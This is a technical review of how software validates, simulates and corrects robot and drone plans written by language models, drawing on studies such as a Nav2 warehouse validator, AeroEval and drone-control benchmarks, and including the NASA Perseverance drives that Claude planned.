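SPINE completed 94.3% of its missions in simulation. The failures came from a mission with two radio towers. In some runs the robot inspected one tower, found damage and reported the mission complete without visiting the other. The validator checks only the syntax of the skill that ends a mission, so it did not reject these early endings.

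On the real robot, the laser scanner couldn't detect obstacles closer than about 1 m. They disappeared from the obstacle map as the robot approached, and the robot tried to drive through them until a person took over. Checking the path against the map again would not have helped, because the map showed the path as clear.

### Conflicts between instructions

A plan can be unacceptable even when each of its instructions is acceptable. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, used language models to direct a simulated fleet of 20 robots. In three of 13 runs, the saved plan sent a robot to collect cargo that another robot was already due to carry. Both assignments named existing robots and places, so only a rule that compares assignments, such as one that allows a single carrier per load, can detect the duplicate.

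Chae and colleagues built a validator with many such rules for warehouse robots that run Nav2, a common open-source navigation system. A language model turns the operator's instruction into what they call a policy, a JSON description of where the robot should go and which restrictions apply. The policy can contain:

- destinations in order, and zones the robot must pass through
- zones to avoid, either for a period of up to 1,440 minutes (one day) or between two stated times
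- a cost for crossing a zone, which is a whole number from 0 to 252
- a distance of 0.1 to 10 m to keep from people or forklifts
- rules for a fire alarm or a low battery, such as opening a passage that is normally closed

A higher cost makes Nav2 less likely to choose a route through a zone. The maximum cost is 252 because Nav2 reserves 253 to 255 for obstacles and unknown space. If a zone had a cost of 254, Nav2 would treat it as an obstacle.

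After checking types, names and ranges, the validator checks whether the fields contradict each other. It rejects a policy that requires the robot to both cross and avoid a zone, or that gives the same zone two different costs. It then compares the policy with restrictions already in force. If the operator closed Zone A for 30 minutes and now asks for a delivery through Zone A, the validator rejects the new policy instead of silently dropping Zone A from the route and sending the robot another way.

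Acceptance is all or nothing. In symbols, m is the current mission, u is the proposed policy, r is the set of restrictions in force, and e is the state of events such as alarms. The validator computes V(u; r, e), which is either an approved version of u or a rejection:

- If V approves u, the approved version replaces m.
- If V rejects u, the robot continues with m.

The validator never applies only the valid part of a policy or changes an invalid number to the nearest valid one. It can make only harmless changes to a proposed policy before approving it, such as removing a repeated destination.

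Permanent and timed restrictions carry over to the next mission, but an operator has to repeat an ordinary restriction if the robot should keep avoiding that zone.

Some systems accept part of an invalid command. The robot command parser in *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) first tries to keep the valid parts of a command and discard unexpected ones. This saves some usable commands, but it is risky when the discarded part is a restriction. If a model writes a correct destination and a malformed instruction to avoid Zone A, keeping only the destination may send the robot through Zone A.

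### What the Nav2 validator caught

Chae and colleagues first tested the software with 37 deliberate faults. Eight were failed connections to the model or broken JSON, which the system rejected before they reached the validator. The other 29 were eight errors of structure or type, eleven of names or ranges, and ten of timing or conflict. The system rejected all 37, kept the previous mission each time, and sent nothing from the faulty policy to the robot. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so the result shows that the code enforces its rules but gives little evidence of how many of a model's own mistakes break those rules.

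The team also gave the validator two well-formed policies that did not match the operator's intention. It accepted both, as the team expected.

To test real model output, the researchers wrote 150 English commands with the help of AI. The commands covered ten kinds of request, each in five styles, including direct orders, indirect hints and sentences with corrections in the middle. Four small models running on a local computer translated the commands into policies, with 15 worked examples in the prompt. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a conventional program that looks for keywords. A policy counted as correct only if every destination, restriction and number matched the reference answer.

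| Method | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Declined by the model or program | Rejected by the validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword program | 44 | 101 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 107 | 20 | 0 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 10 | 3 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 141 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 142 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The validator accepted every correct policy. It rejected 23 of 43 wrong policies from Llama 3.1-8B and one of four from Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B made far fewer mistakes, but most of its wrong policies broke none of the validator's rules. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, with one wrong policy rejected and seven accepted, though these numbers are small.

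In the extreme case, the validator rejected none of the keyword program's policies, although two thirds of them were wrong. The policies always had the right form because fixed code produced them.

One of Qwen2.5-7B's rejected policies answered the command "Go to WP3 with traversal cost 5 for A and 200 for B." The model gave the correct destination and costs, but added a zone to pass through that nobody had requested:

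```
"via_zones": [{"dest": {"x": 0, "y": 0, "yaw": 0}}]
```

The field should contain zone names, but this entry is a set of coordinates. The validator reported that the field contained something other than text and rejected the whole policy. A system that discarded only the bad entry would have done better in this case, because the remaining policy was exactly what the operator wanted.

Llama 3.1-8B made a similar mistake that the validator didn't catch. The operator wanted the robot to go to WP5 through Zone B. The model included WP5 but added a second destination at (0,0,0). The validator accepted the policy because destinations may be coordinates as well as names, and (0,0,0) is valid. The robot would have delivered its load and then driven to the origin of the map. In another answer, the same model added a destination with empty coordinates, which the validator rejected. A schema that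 allowed only registered waypoints as destinations would have excluded both added destinations.

Across the four models, the validator accepted 40 wrong policies, some with more than one error. In 25 of them, the model had added a zone to cross or something to avoid that the operator hadn't mentioned. These additions often cause only a detour but can make a destination unreachable. Twelve policies had a missing, extra or misplaced destination. Six had wrong costs, in at least one case because the model read a cost of 40 as a 40-minute ban. Another six left out a zone to avoid or a distance to keep from people. Chae and colleagues consider these omissions the most in need of review, because they weaken a restriction the operator asked for.

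### Why a dropped clause leaves nothing to detect

The validator's verdict, V(u; r, e), depends on the policy, the restrictions in force and current events, but not on the operator's request. Suppose one operator says "go to WP5 and keep out of Zone C", and another says only "go to WP5". If the model drops the second half of the longer request, both operators get the same policy, and the validator must give both the same verdict. No additional rule about the policy can distinguish the two cases unless it requires every policy to mention Zone C.

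In one test, four models received 100 contradictory commands. Some commands told the robot to go through a zone and also stay out of it, and others gave two incompatible final destinations or overlapping time limits. Llama 3.1-8B identified the contradiction in 45 commands, and the system as a whole blocked 96. The corresponding figures were 77 and 97 for Qwen2.5-7B, 92 and 99 for Qwen3-8B, and 100 and 100 for Qwen3.5-9B. When a model missed a contradiction but copied both halves into the policy, the validator could find the conflict and reject it. This happened most often with the weaker models.

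The keyword program blocked only 24 of the 100. It usually picked up one half of a contradiction and missed the other, so the resulting policy contained no conflict. A translation that loses information can therefore look more consistent than the original request.

A plan can also go wrong after it has been accepted. In one run by Tuzov and colleagues, replanning removed a robot from the group that the operator had asked to move. The navigation software then reported that all the robots had arrived. This was true of the robots still in the group, but the removed robot was still at its starting position.

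### How far the Nav2 results go

The same researchers wrote the Nav2 study's commands, prompt, worked examples, keyword program and reference answers. The models may do worse on instructions from warehouse staff, who would phrase things in ways the researchers didn't think of. The 150 commands are also variations on ten requests, so they provide less evidence than 150 unrelated ones would. All four models are small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, and larger ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The version of the validator in the language test didn't compare each policy with restrictions already in force, which the researchers tested separately.

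The team also measured how accepted policies change a robot's route, in a simulated warehouse and with a small robot in a maze. Knowing in advance that a corridor was blocked cut the robot's journey in the maze from 62 seconds to 40. Across three tasks, policies reduced travel time by 18% to 25% in simulation and 23% to 35% in the maze. The researchers supplied correct policies for these trips, so the savings show the value of the information and not the reliability of the language model. Nav2 used the restrictions only when planning the overall route, not when steering around nearby obstacles, so a robot could in principle swerve into a forbidden zone.

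### The same gap in other systems

Tuzov and colleagues ran five models on local hardware and checked 1,100 plans. Of these, 259 failed. The most common faults were in the details of formations (82) and the structure of the plan (81). Another 34 had faulty goals, and 34 were not readable JSON. Only one failed mainly because of a wrong robot identifier, possibly because a list of robots is easy to copy from a prompt.

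Asking the software that runs the models to enforce a schema didn't reliably reduce these failures. With a schema, the pass rate for the smallest Qwen model rose from 70.0% to 77.7%. For Qwen 3.5-9B on the same hardware, it fell from 87.3% to 19.1%. The study doesn't establish the cause, but the result is a reason to keep a validator even when a schema is supposed to ensure that the output has the right form.

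Passing these tests was no guarantee of a correct plan. One test checked that the plan named the right robots and gave them separate goals, but not that the goals were the places the operator had specified. In a simulation, an operator asked for four robots to form a column. The model placed the three followers beside the leader instead of behind it, with these offsets in metres:

```
offsets_x = [0, 0, 0]
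offsets_y = [1.5, -1.5, 3.0]
```

The lists had the right length and contained ordinary numbers, so the validator accepted them and the robots lined up side by side. The error was visible only in the formation's shape. On the next move, the route planner found no path for the leader.

A validator could catch this mistake if the plan also had to name the formation. It could then check that the followers in a "column" are behind the leader. This works only if the model names the right formation. If the request was for a column and the model wrote "row" with matching offsets, the plan would pass the check.

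Language models outside robotics also produce well-formed outputs that are wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested language models that take food orders. Enforcing a schema raised Llama 3.1-8B's share of well-formed orders from 68.7% to 100%, but only 36% of its orders were right. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B produced well-formed orders every time, with or without enforcement, and was right 81% to 83% of the time. In one case, a small model accepted a complete order for satay noodles, which were on the menu, when it should have refused because of an allergy.

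## Testing a plan in simulation and against the operator's request

The Nav2 validator accepted 40 wrong policies because it checked them against rules but not against what the operator wanted. Running a plan in a simulator first records what the machine would do, so a person or program can compare that with the request.

Suppose the planner has the survey drone fly back and forth over a field in parallel lanes 30 m apart, a spacing the survey skill permits. From a height of 20 m, the camera covers a strip only 24 m wide, so the photographs miss a 6 m strip between adjacent lanes. These gaps aren't stated in the plan, but a simulator that marks the ground the camera covers will show them.

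A trial run can also show that the drone hits a building between two waypoints, points its camera away from the tower it is inspecting, or finds a missing person and keeps searching instead of following them. Code can detect some of these faults from a list of waypoints, as it does for no-fly zones in FRAMe. This is much harder when the plan is a program that reacts to sensor readings, because the route depends on what happens during the flight.

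### Correcting a program after a simulated flight

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Closed-Loop UAV Operation with Semantic Observations*, built a correction loop around AirSim, a drone simulator with realistic physics. One copy of o3-mini writes a program for the drone, and AirSim runs it. After each action, ordinary code subtracts the drone's previous position and heading from the new ones and describes the change in a sentence, such as "the drone flew 5 m east while facing north." A second copy of o3-mini compares these sentences with the request and approves the flight or explains what went wrong. If something went wrong, the first copy uses the explanation to rewrite the program.

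In one example, the drone had to inspect a square area, climb, and fly the same square in reverse. The first program sent the drone west instead of east at the twelfth action. The evaluator detected the error, and the second program was correct.

The researchers tested the loop on 20 tasks that needed 6 to 19 actions each. A program succeeded only if every action matched a reference flight. The success rate was 66.7% without correction and 85.0% with the loop. It was 73.3% when the evaluator received raw numbers instead of sentences. When a single model both wrote and judged the program, the rate was 50.0%, lower than without correction. Success fell slightly after about six rounds of correction, which the researchers attribute to models making unnecessary changes when they receive criticism.

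In a separate test, the evaluator approved 98.3% of correct flights but also 10% of faulty ones.

### Replacing the simulator with a language model

Setting up a physics simulator takes expertise, and long missions can be slow to simulate. In *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation*, Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the simulator with a language model that reads the program and describes the flight it would produce. Its prompt defines the drone's commands and coordinate system and gives examples. An evaluator then compares the description with the request, as in the original loop.

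They tested the finished programs in AirSim and in Gazebo, another physics simulator. In the Gazebo tests, the real autopilot software, PX4, flew a simulated drone. This method, called software-in-the-loop simulation, can also reveal commands that the autopilot rejects. The table gives success rates in percent on the same 20 tasks.

| What the evaluator judged | AirSim, o3-mini | AirSim, o4-mini | PX4, o3-mini | PX4, o4-mini |
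|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program itself | 43.3 | 33.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| Numbers from a physics simulator | 73.3 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| Sentences from a physics simulator | 85.0 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 93.3 |
| A language model's description of the flight | 85.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 93.3 |

Text-based simulation did about as well as the physics simulator. Describing the flight step by step evidently matters, because judging the program directly gave much worse results. With o3-mini in AirSim, direct judging did worse than making no corrections. *VerifyLLM* (2025) also found that three simple ways of having a language model check a household plan did little to improve it, and one of them added many unnecessary steps.

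The tasks suited text-based simulation, though. Most were geometric patterns flown in open airspace in AirSim, so a model could work out the route by adding up the movements in the program. There were no buildings for the drone to hit, so the physics simulator couldn't show one of its main advantages, detecting collisions. The researchers also tried eight tasks on a real drone and eight on a small ground vehicle, with success rates of 87.5% to 91.7%. However, the vehicle's tasks were also patterns, and the drone's came from the same set of 20.

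### AeroEval's stages

Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, tested drone programs in a simulated world with roads, buildings, farms and radio towers. Their system checks each program in several stages:

1. A parser reads the program and reports the location of any syntax error.
2. Code checks that every call refers to a function the drone's software provides, and a language model checks that the calls come in a sensible order.
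3. A language model lists the phases, limits and transitions in the request and looks for matching logic in the program. It can notice, for example, that a delivery program never returns to the depot.
4. The program flies a simulated drone, while software records the drone's position, heading and events such as the detection of a person.
5. If the task has one correct route, code compares the flight with it, allowing 2 m of error at each waypoint. Otherwise a language model judges whether the flight met the request.

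When a check fails, AeroEval produces a diagnosis containing the failed stage, the fault, the evidence and a suggested correction. The model that wrote the program uses the diagnosis to revise it. AeroEval then checks the new version from the first stage, because a change to the route can introduce a new syntax error. If no version passes within 15 attempts, a person takes over.

Astu and colleagues ran five kinds of mission ten times each, using o3-mini both to write the plans and to judge them. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

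| Mission | One attempt, without AeroEval | With AeroEval |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery to several places | 2 | 10 |
| Farm survey | 1 | 8 |
| Cable inspection | 9 | 10 |
| Radio tower inspection | 0 | 6 |
| Search for a person and follow | 5 | 10 |
| Total out of 50 | 17 | 44 |

A run counted as successful if AeroEval's own checks accepted the program, so some of the 44 may still have been wrong. AeroEval also had up to 15 attempts per run, while the original generator had one. A successful run took about two minutes for a search but up to 2.4 hours for a tower inspection.

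The simulated flight caught many faults that the earlier stages missed. Of 293 programs, 151 passed the checks on syntax, calls and intent, but 103 of those then failed during the simulation or the evaluation of the flight.

The researchers also ran the code checks and the flight check separately, with up to three rewrites per run, to measure how much each contributed. On average, 44% of runs succeeded with only the code checks and 56% with only the flight check, compared with 88% for the full system. Without the flight check, the drone hit a building in 8 of 10 delivery runs and started from the wrong edge in all 10 farm surveys. Without the code checks, 4 of 10 search programs contained invalid calls.

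The 88% success rate is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, which had the same rate with up to 15 attempts. Successful tower inspections in that experiment needed about 11 attempts on average, but this comparison allowed only four. The size of the combined gain is therefore uncertain, although the two sets of checks clearly catch different faults.

Adding AeroEval also improved the correction loop that Wang and colleagues built around AirSim. The loop completed 11 of 20 navigation tasks on its own and 19 with AeroEval, succeeding at nine it had previously failed and failing one it had previously completed. Code compared these flights with reference routes, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. But the loop on its own had an 85% success rate in its original tests and only 55% in this one. Astu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so part of the improvement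 may reflect an unusually low starting point.

### Judging geometry from text

When a mission has no single correct route, AeroEval's judge receives a list of the drone's positions, headings and hovering times, and a description of the obstacles in ordinary language. It must infer from these whether the drone hit anything or missed part of the field.

Suppose the survey drone's record contains the positions (0, 0) and (40, 30), both at a height of 20 m, and the description mentions a 25 m mast at (20, 16). Both positions are more than 24 m from the mast, so the flight looks safe at first glance. The distance from the mast to the straight line between them is

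|30 × 20 − 40 × 16| / 50 = 0.8 m

A drone more than 1.6 m wide would hit the mast, and a narrower one would pass dangerously close. Ordinary code can do this calculation for every leg and obstacle, while a language model may skip it or get it wrong.

Experts labelled 15 flights to test AeroEval's judge, o3-mini. The judge accepted all 3 good flights, but also 3 of the 12 faulty ones. Asking it again would rarely have exposed a mistake, because it gave the same verdict three times in a row on 14 of the 15 flights.

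Each rewrite gives even a strict judge another chance to accept a faulty program. If a model wrote only faulty programs and the judge had an independent 25% chance of accepting each one, the chance of at least one acceptance in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or about 99%. AeroEval's judge must have been stricter than that on tower inspections, where only 6 of the 70 programs that reached the flight stage passed.

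*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) handles more of the geometry in code. It builds a simulated copy of a scene from the map a robot makes with its camera. After a trial run, code lists what changed, including distances between objects and whether one object is on top of another. GPT-5 then compares the list with the request. When the task was to put a bell pepper in a cooler, GPT-5 could report that the pepper was on the cooler instead of inside it.

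With this feedback and fixed error messages about impossible steps, GPT-5's success rate as a planner rose from 24% to 88% over five tasks, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano's rose from 0% to 12%. The researchers checked the judge's final verdicts by hand and found few errors. In one task, however, the judge twice rejected a tower of blocks because it was not inside a box, although the request did not require this.

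### False declarations of arrival

A plan can also fail because the model wrongly reports that the job is done. In September 2026, Park, Lee and colleagues tested ten models that flew drones step by step from camera images (*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*). Given an instruction such as "go to the black SUV", the model could fly towards a point in the image, turn, pause to think, or declare that it had arrived. Every reply had to follow a JSON schema. The declaration is `{"action": "finished"}`, which the controller can carry out anywhere because the drone responds by holding its position.

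A flight succeeded if the model declared arrival at least once while the target was in view and within 5 m, or 2.5 m indoors. One small model that the researchers had trained for the task declared arrival 16.2 m from the target, with the target out of view. In a second simulator, Isaac Sim, Qwen3.5-27B declared arrival in 27 of 28 flights, but in 23 of those it was never close enough when it did so. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, came within 5 m of a target at the seventh step but never declared arrival in 83 steps.

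The scoring is lenient because a false declaration doesn't end the flight. Qwen3.5-27B made about 39 declarations per flight in AirSim. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model there, succeeded in 64.4% of flights and made 2.5 declarations per flight. A real system that moved on to the next step of a mission after the first declaration would probably succeed less often.

Trials of DroneServer also produced false reports of success. If the target is a registered waypoint, code can compare its coordinates with the drone's position before accepting a report. A target like a black SUV isn't registered, so the system needs separate evidence, such as a second detector or a person watching the video. In Park and colleagues' tests with real drones, a human observer judged every report of success.

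### Showing the plan to the operator

A model that checks whether a plan matches the request can misinterpret the request in the same way as the model that wrote the plan, especially if both are copies of the same model. The operator knows what the request meant, so many designers show the operator a preview of the plan and ask for confirmation.

Gauthier and colleagues asked 93 people to predict whether robot plans would succeed. The participants saw either a video of the robot's map or a simulated run of the plan. The simulation helped them recognise plans with impossible steps, improving their accuracy by up to 18%. For example, people easily overlook that a one-armed robot has to open a fridge before it picks up the mug that goes inside. The improvement was not statistically significant for plans that ran to the end but might have produced the wrong result. The simulation therefore helped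 most with faults that a validator could also have caught, though the study covered only a few plans.

Operators may also want to change a plan after seeing it. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 35 people use a two-armed robot for jobs such as setting a table. GPT-5.1 wrote the plans, and each participant tried three versions of the software. One hid the steps of the plan, one listed the main steps, and one also let participants replay and edit every step. Participants felt more in control with the editing version than with the one that hid the steps, and found the robot's behaviour easier to understand. But they didn't complete significantly more of the task, and editing was more work than reading the list (workload scores of 37.9 and 29.9). All three versions previewed the plan in simulation, so the study doesn't measure the value of the preview itself.

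Six participants noticed that similar requests produced different plans. An operator's approval should therefore apply to one exact plan, which the software stores and runs without querying the model again. If the model generates a new version, the operator needs to see that one too.

A preview of the route doesn't always show that the model has missed a restriction. If the model drops an instruction to keep out of Zone C but the planned route happens to avoid the zone, the preview looks right. The robot could still enter the zone if it has to reroute around an obstacle. Listing the restrictions next to the map would let the operator notice that one is missing.

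### The Perseverance drives

Expert review was part of the first AI-planned drives on another planet. On December 8 and 10, 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed waypoints on Mars that Anthropic's Claude had written, driving 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second. Human planners normally choose the waypoints in advance, usually no more than 100 m apart, because signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer by remote control.

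Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned a rover's route from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language. NASA's engineers then ran them through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to test whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. The simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route.

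NASA writes that Claude created a safe route without input from human route planners, but the engineers who reviewed it made minor changes. Ground-level images, which Claude hadn't received, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor, and the engineers divided that part of the route more finely. The rover also has its own system, AutoNav, for steering around obstacles between waypoints.

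The drives show that a language model can write a route that passes NASA's checks with few changes and that a rover can follow, but they give little evidence of how often such routes fail. Even if half of them failed, two drives in a row would succeed a quarter of the time. The drives also tested Claude, the simulation, the engineers and AutoNav together, so they don't show what would have happened with the unedited route. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time they spend planning routes, even with review.

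### Hazards missing from the simulator

Like a validator, a simulator can't detect a collision with something missing from its map, such as a new power line. The sand ripples on Mars were a similar problem because the planner lacked a clear view of them until someone looked at better images.

Building the simulation from the robot's own map saves work but copies the map's mistakes, including wrong labels. For a safety test, Gauthier and colleagues changed the label of a plastic toy to "bomb", and their system treated the toy as a bomb. If a real hazard had a harmless label, the system would treat it as harmless, and the judge would have no basis for rejecting the plan.

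Real trials can leave out the same hazards that a simulation does. Astu and colleagues flew three of their accepted programs on a small drone, once each, and all three flights succeeded. But the flights took place in an open field about 50 m in radius, so they didn't test whether the programs would avoid real buildings.

A simulator can also misrepresent time. The Isaac Sim tests by Park and colleagues ran about 11 times slower than real time, so while a model spent four seconds choosing an action, a moving target travelled for only about 0.4 seconds of simulated time. In these tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 67% of flights when the moving target was already visible and 83% when it had to find the target first. In AirSim, where slow replies were a greater handicap, it succeeded in 55% and 47.5% respectively. With real drones, whose video and command links added delay, it failed all ten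 flights with moving targets.

The small model that had declared arrival 16.2 m too early replied in 0.6 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It succeeded in five of its ten real flights with moving targets. An operator who chose between the two models by simulator score would have picked the wrong one for those flights.

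## What the system does after an invalid output

When a check or a simulated flight exposes a fault, the software can reject the whole plan, drop the faulty part, clip a number to its limit, repair the fault in some other way, ask the model again, ask a person, or switch to a fallback behaviour that the designers chose in advance. Several of these responses can produce a plan that passes every check but no longer does what the operator asked.

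In the survey-drone example, the planner wrote `goto(WP9)` instead of `goto(WP4)`, but the register ends at WP6. It also wrote a height of 200 m instead of 20 m, which is above the 30 m limit. The table covers each fault separately, with the rest of the plan correct.

| Response | `height=200` | `goto(WP9)` |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole plan | The drone stays on the ground | The drone stays on the ground |
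| Drop the faulty step | The drone visits the barn and lands without surveying | The drone surveys the field without visiting the barn |
| Clip to the limit | The drone surveys from 30 m | 9 becomes 6, and the drone visits the wrong place |
| Repair locally | Removing a zero gives 20 m, but this is a guess | Code finds WP4 if the register describes it as "beside the barn" |
| Ask the model again | Probably 20 m, possibly 30 m | Probably WP4, if the prompt describes the waypoints |
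| Ask the operator | 20 m | WP4 |
| Use a fallback | The drone stays on the ground, or hovers if it is already flying | The same |

### Rejecting the plan or dropping a part of it

Rejecting the whole plan is safe while the drone is on the ground, because nothing moves. If a mission is already under way, the all-or-nothing validator that Chae and colleagues built for warehouse robots keeps it running, which can be the wrong choice if the new instruction was meant to end it. For example, if the operator tells the drone to stop surveying and come back, but the model leaves a bracket out of its reply, the validator rejects the reply and the drone goes on surveying. Operators therefore need a way to stop the machine that doesn't involve the language model, such as the return switch on the remote control described in PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*.

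The system can drop the faulty part of a plan and keep the rest. This is safe when the faulty part was only a suggestion. In *MMP-A*, for example, code deletes any waypoints that a model proposes inside obstacles, and adds the start or the goal if the model left it out. A second model removes waypoints that are in dead ends or too close to walls.

Deleting a waypoint does little harm here because A*, the conventional route-finding algorithm, still computes the path. A* repeatedly explores the place s with the lowest estimated total cost, and the waypoints only add a term to that estimate:

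f(s) = g(s) + h(s) + 0.7ᵏ × c(s, t)

Here g(s) is the cost of the path from the start to s, h(s) is the estimated cost from s to the goal, and c(s, t) is the cost from s to the current waypoint t. The exponent k is the number of waypoints the search has already reached. The first waypoint has full weight, but once the search has reached five, the weight is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so a misplaced waypoint late in the list has little influence.

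On 200 maze-like maps, this method always found a valid path, and the paths were only about 2% longer than the shortest possible. When models wrote the whole path, fewer than 10% of the paths were valid. Poor waypoints added computing time. The search took 3% to 19% fewer operations than plain A* when GPT-4o-mini proposed the waypoints, but 50% to 81% more when the weaker Qwen2.5-7B proposed them.

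The survey drone's waypoints are places the operator wants it to visit, so dropping one changes the mission. It can also change what later steps do. If the plan ended with `goto(WP9)` and `land()`, dropping the `goto` would make the drone land wherever it finished the survey. Dropping a restriction is worse, because the machine may then enter a place the operator had put off limits. Software that drops a step should at least recheck the remaining plan from the beginning and tell the operator what is missing.

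### Clipping a number to its limit

Clipping replaces an out-of-range number with the nearest permitted one, so under a 30 m height limit, 200 m becomes 30 m. The drone can fly safely at that height, but each pixel of its photographs covers 1.5 times as much ground in each direction as from 20 m. The model probably wrote an extra zero, so 20 m is a better guess than 30 m. Clipping changes 31, 200 and 5,000 m to 30 m regardless of the likely mistake. Designers could reduce such errors by clipping only values slightly over the limit and rejecting the rest.

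Clipping is safest when it makes the machine more cautious without changing the job. If the model outputs a speed of 25 m/s and the limit is 15 m/s, the drone takes the same photographs more slowly. Clipping the distance to keep from people can make the machine less cautious. If the operator asks for 15 m and the largest permitted value is 10 m, the robot can go closer to people than the operator wanted. Clipping a coordinate changes the destination. If the geofence is 100 m east of the take-off point, a waypoint 130 m east would move to the geofence, 30 m from where the operator wanted the drone.

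In PEACE, Uysal and colleagues' drone system with one model call per mission, a safety layer checks every movement command before it reaches the autopilot. If the target height is outside the permitted band, the layer clips it. If the target position is outside the geofence, the layer aborts the command and sends a description of the failure to the planner, which may replan a limited number of times.

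The evidence for this design is preliminary. Only eight of the 108 test requests were in the safety-violation category, and Uysal and colleagues don't report how often the layer responded correctly. Their list of recurring failures includes commands that the layer rejected for breaching the height limit, which doesn't fit the description of clipping.

Clipping can also make later steps wrong if they depend on the original number. Suppose the model commands a drone to take off to 40 m and then descend by 20 m, ending at 20 m. If the software clips the first height to 30 m, the drone ends at 10 m. Both 30 m and 10 m are within the limits, so no further check fails. The software needs to report the clipping so that the model can revise the second step.

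### Repairing a near miss

Some faults have only one sensible repair. The survey drone's region is a bow tie because the planner listed the corners of a square in the wrong order. Four points can form a closed outline in three ways, and when they are the corners of a square, only one of the three has no crossing sides, so code can restore the square without guessing if the corners are correct. But if one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, none of the three outlines crosses itself, so code can't tell which one the operator meant.

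*EFLUX* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general kind of repair for teams of ground robots that move in formation through narrow gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a list of waypoints for each robot, and a validator checks the distances between robots and from robots to obstacles. For robots of radius r with a safety margin δ, the centres of any two must stay at least 2(r + δ) apart. With a radius of 0.2 m and a margin of 0.05 m, the minimum is 0.5 m. If the model puts two robots 0.46 m apart, moving each one 2 cm away from the other fixes the fault.

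The repair software searches for the smallest set of such changes that satisfies the rules, without moving any coordinate by more than a fixed amount. This limit keeps the repair from turning the model's plan into a different one, for instance by sending a robot around the other side of an obstacle. The validator then checks the result. If the repair has increased the violations, the software discards it and keeps the original plan.

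When violations remain, the software sends the model a record of each one, with the rule, the robots or obstacles involved, the position in the list and the size of the error. If the plan is nearly right, the software prompts the model to change only the faulty waypoints. The model gets up to five retries.

With four robots, the full system found a valid plan and completed the task in all 20 trials. Success fell to 95% without the repair step and to 50% without retries. The drop to 50% probably overstates the value of retries. The full system averaged 1.15 attempts per trial, so at least 17 of its 20 trials succeeded on the first attempt, compared with 10 of 20 for the version without retries. Chance or some other difference between the two versions must explain part of the gap. With eight robots in the same space, the full system succeeded in 60% of trials.

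A repair that satisfies distance constraints can still defeat the purpose of a waypoint. Moving a waypoint 20 cm away from a wall makes no difference if the robot is only passing by, but it may leave the robot unable to reach a charger it has to plug in.

### Asking the model again

If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.2, three attempts all fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. But a deterministic model that receives the same prompt again repeats its error, so all three attempts fail with probability 0.2. Most systems fall between these two cases, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half of all requests never fail and the other half fail 40% of the time. A single attempt still fails 20% of the time, but three attempts all fail with probability 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.032, four times the figure for independent attempts.

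Retrying also makes the system accept more plans that are valid but wrong. Suppose each independent attempt has a 70% chance of giving a correct plan, a 10% chance of giving a valid but wrong plan, and a 20% chance of giving an invalid plan. With up to three attempts, the system accepts a correct plan 86.8% of the time, accepts a wrong one 12.4% of the time, and ends with no plan 0.8% of the time.

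The software has to add feedback to the prompt to keep the model from repeating its error. In *LLM-based Robot Task Planning with Exceptional Handling for General Purpose Service Robots*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) add a general reminder. If the answer has the wrong form, the new prompt includes "Please note the format of the answer!" If the answer contains an action the robot doesn't have, the new prompt includes a reminder to use the listed actions. After five consecutive failures, the robot reports that it can't interpret the command.

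The test used 100 commands from a household robot competition's command generator. People judged 83 of the plans correct, and the robot could fully carry out 69. The handler checks the format and the action names, so it misses some faults. When asked for the object on top of the potato chips, the model planned to look for something called "object on top". The plan passed because the robot has an action for finding objects, but its camera software doesn't recognise any object by that name.

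The command parser in *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* gives more specific feedback. If the model's answer still fails after the parser has discarded unexpected details, the software prompts the model again with the original command, the rejected answer and the parser's error message. If the answer is still invalid after a limited number of attempts, the software outputs an empty command.

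On 66 test commands, the full system produced 32 results that matched the reference exactly, 18 that were well formed but different, and 16 that were empty. The same model without the parser and correction loop produced 24 exact matches and 17 unusable answers. Adding them increased the number of exact matches but barely reduced the number of unusable answers.

An empty command is safe only if the rest of the software treats it as a failure. A program that runs a list of steps and then reports success will do the same for an empty list, although the robot has done nothing.

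Feedback can also lead the model to the wrong correction. If the error message for the survey drone gives only the permitted range, 5 to 30 m, the model may choose 30, the nearest permitted value, which has the same effect as clipping. Repeating the operator's request next to the error makes the model more likely to choose 20. For `goto(WP9)`, a list of waypoints with descriptions is more useful than a message that WP9 doesn't exist, because with only that message the model has to guess among the other numbers.

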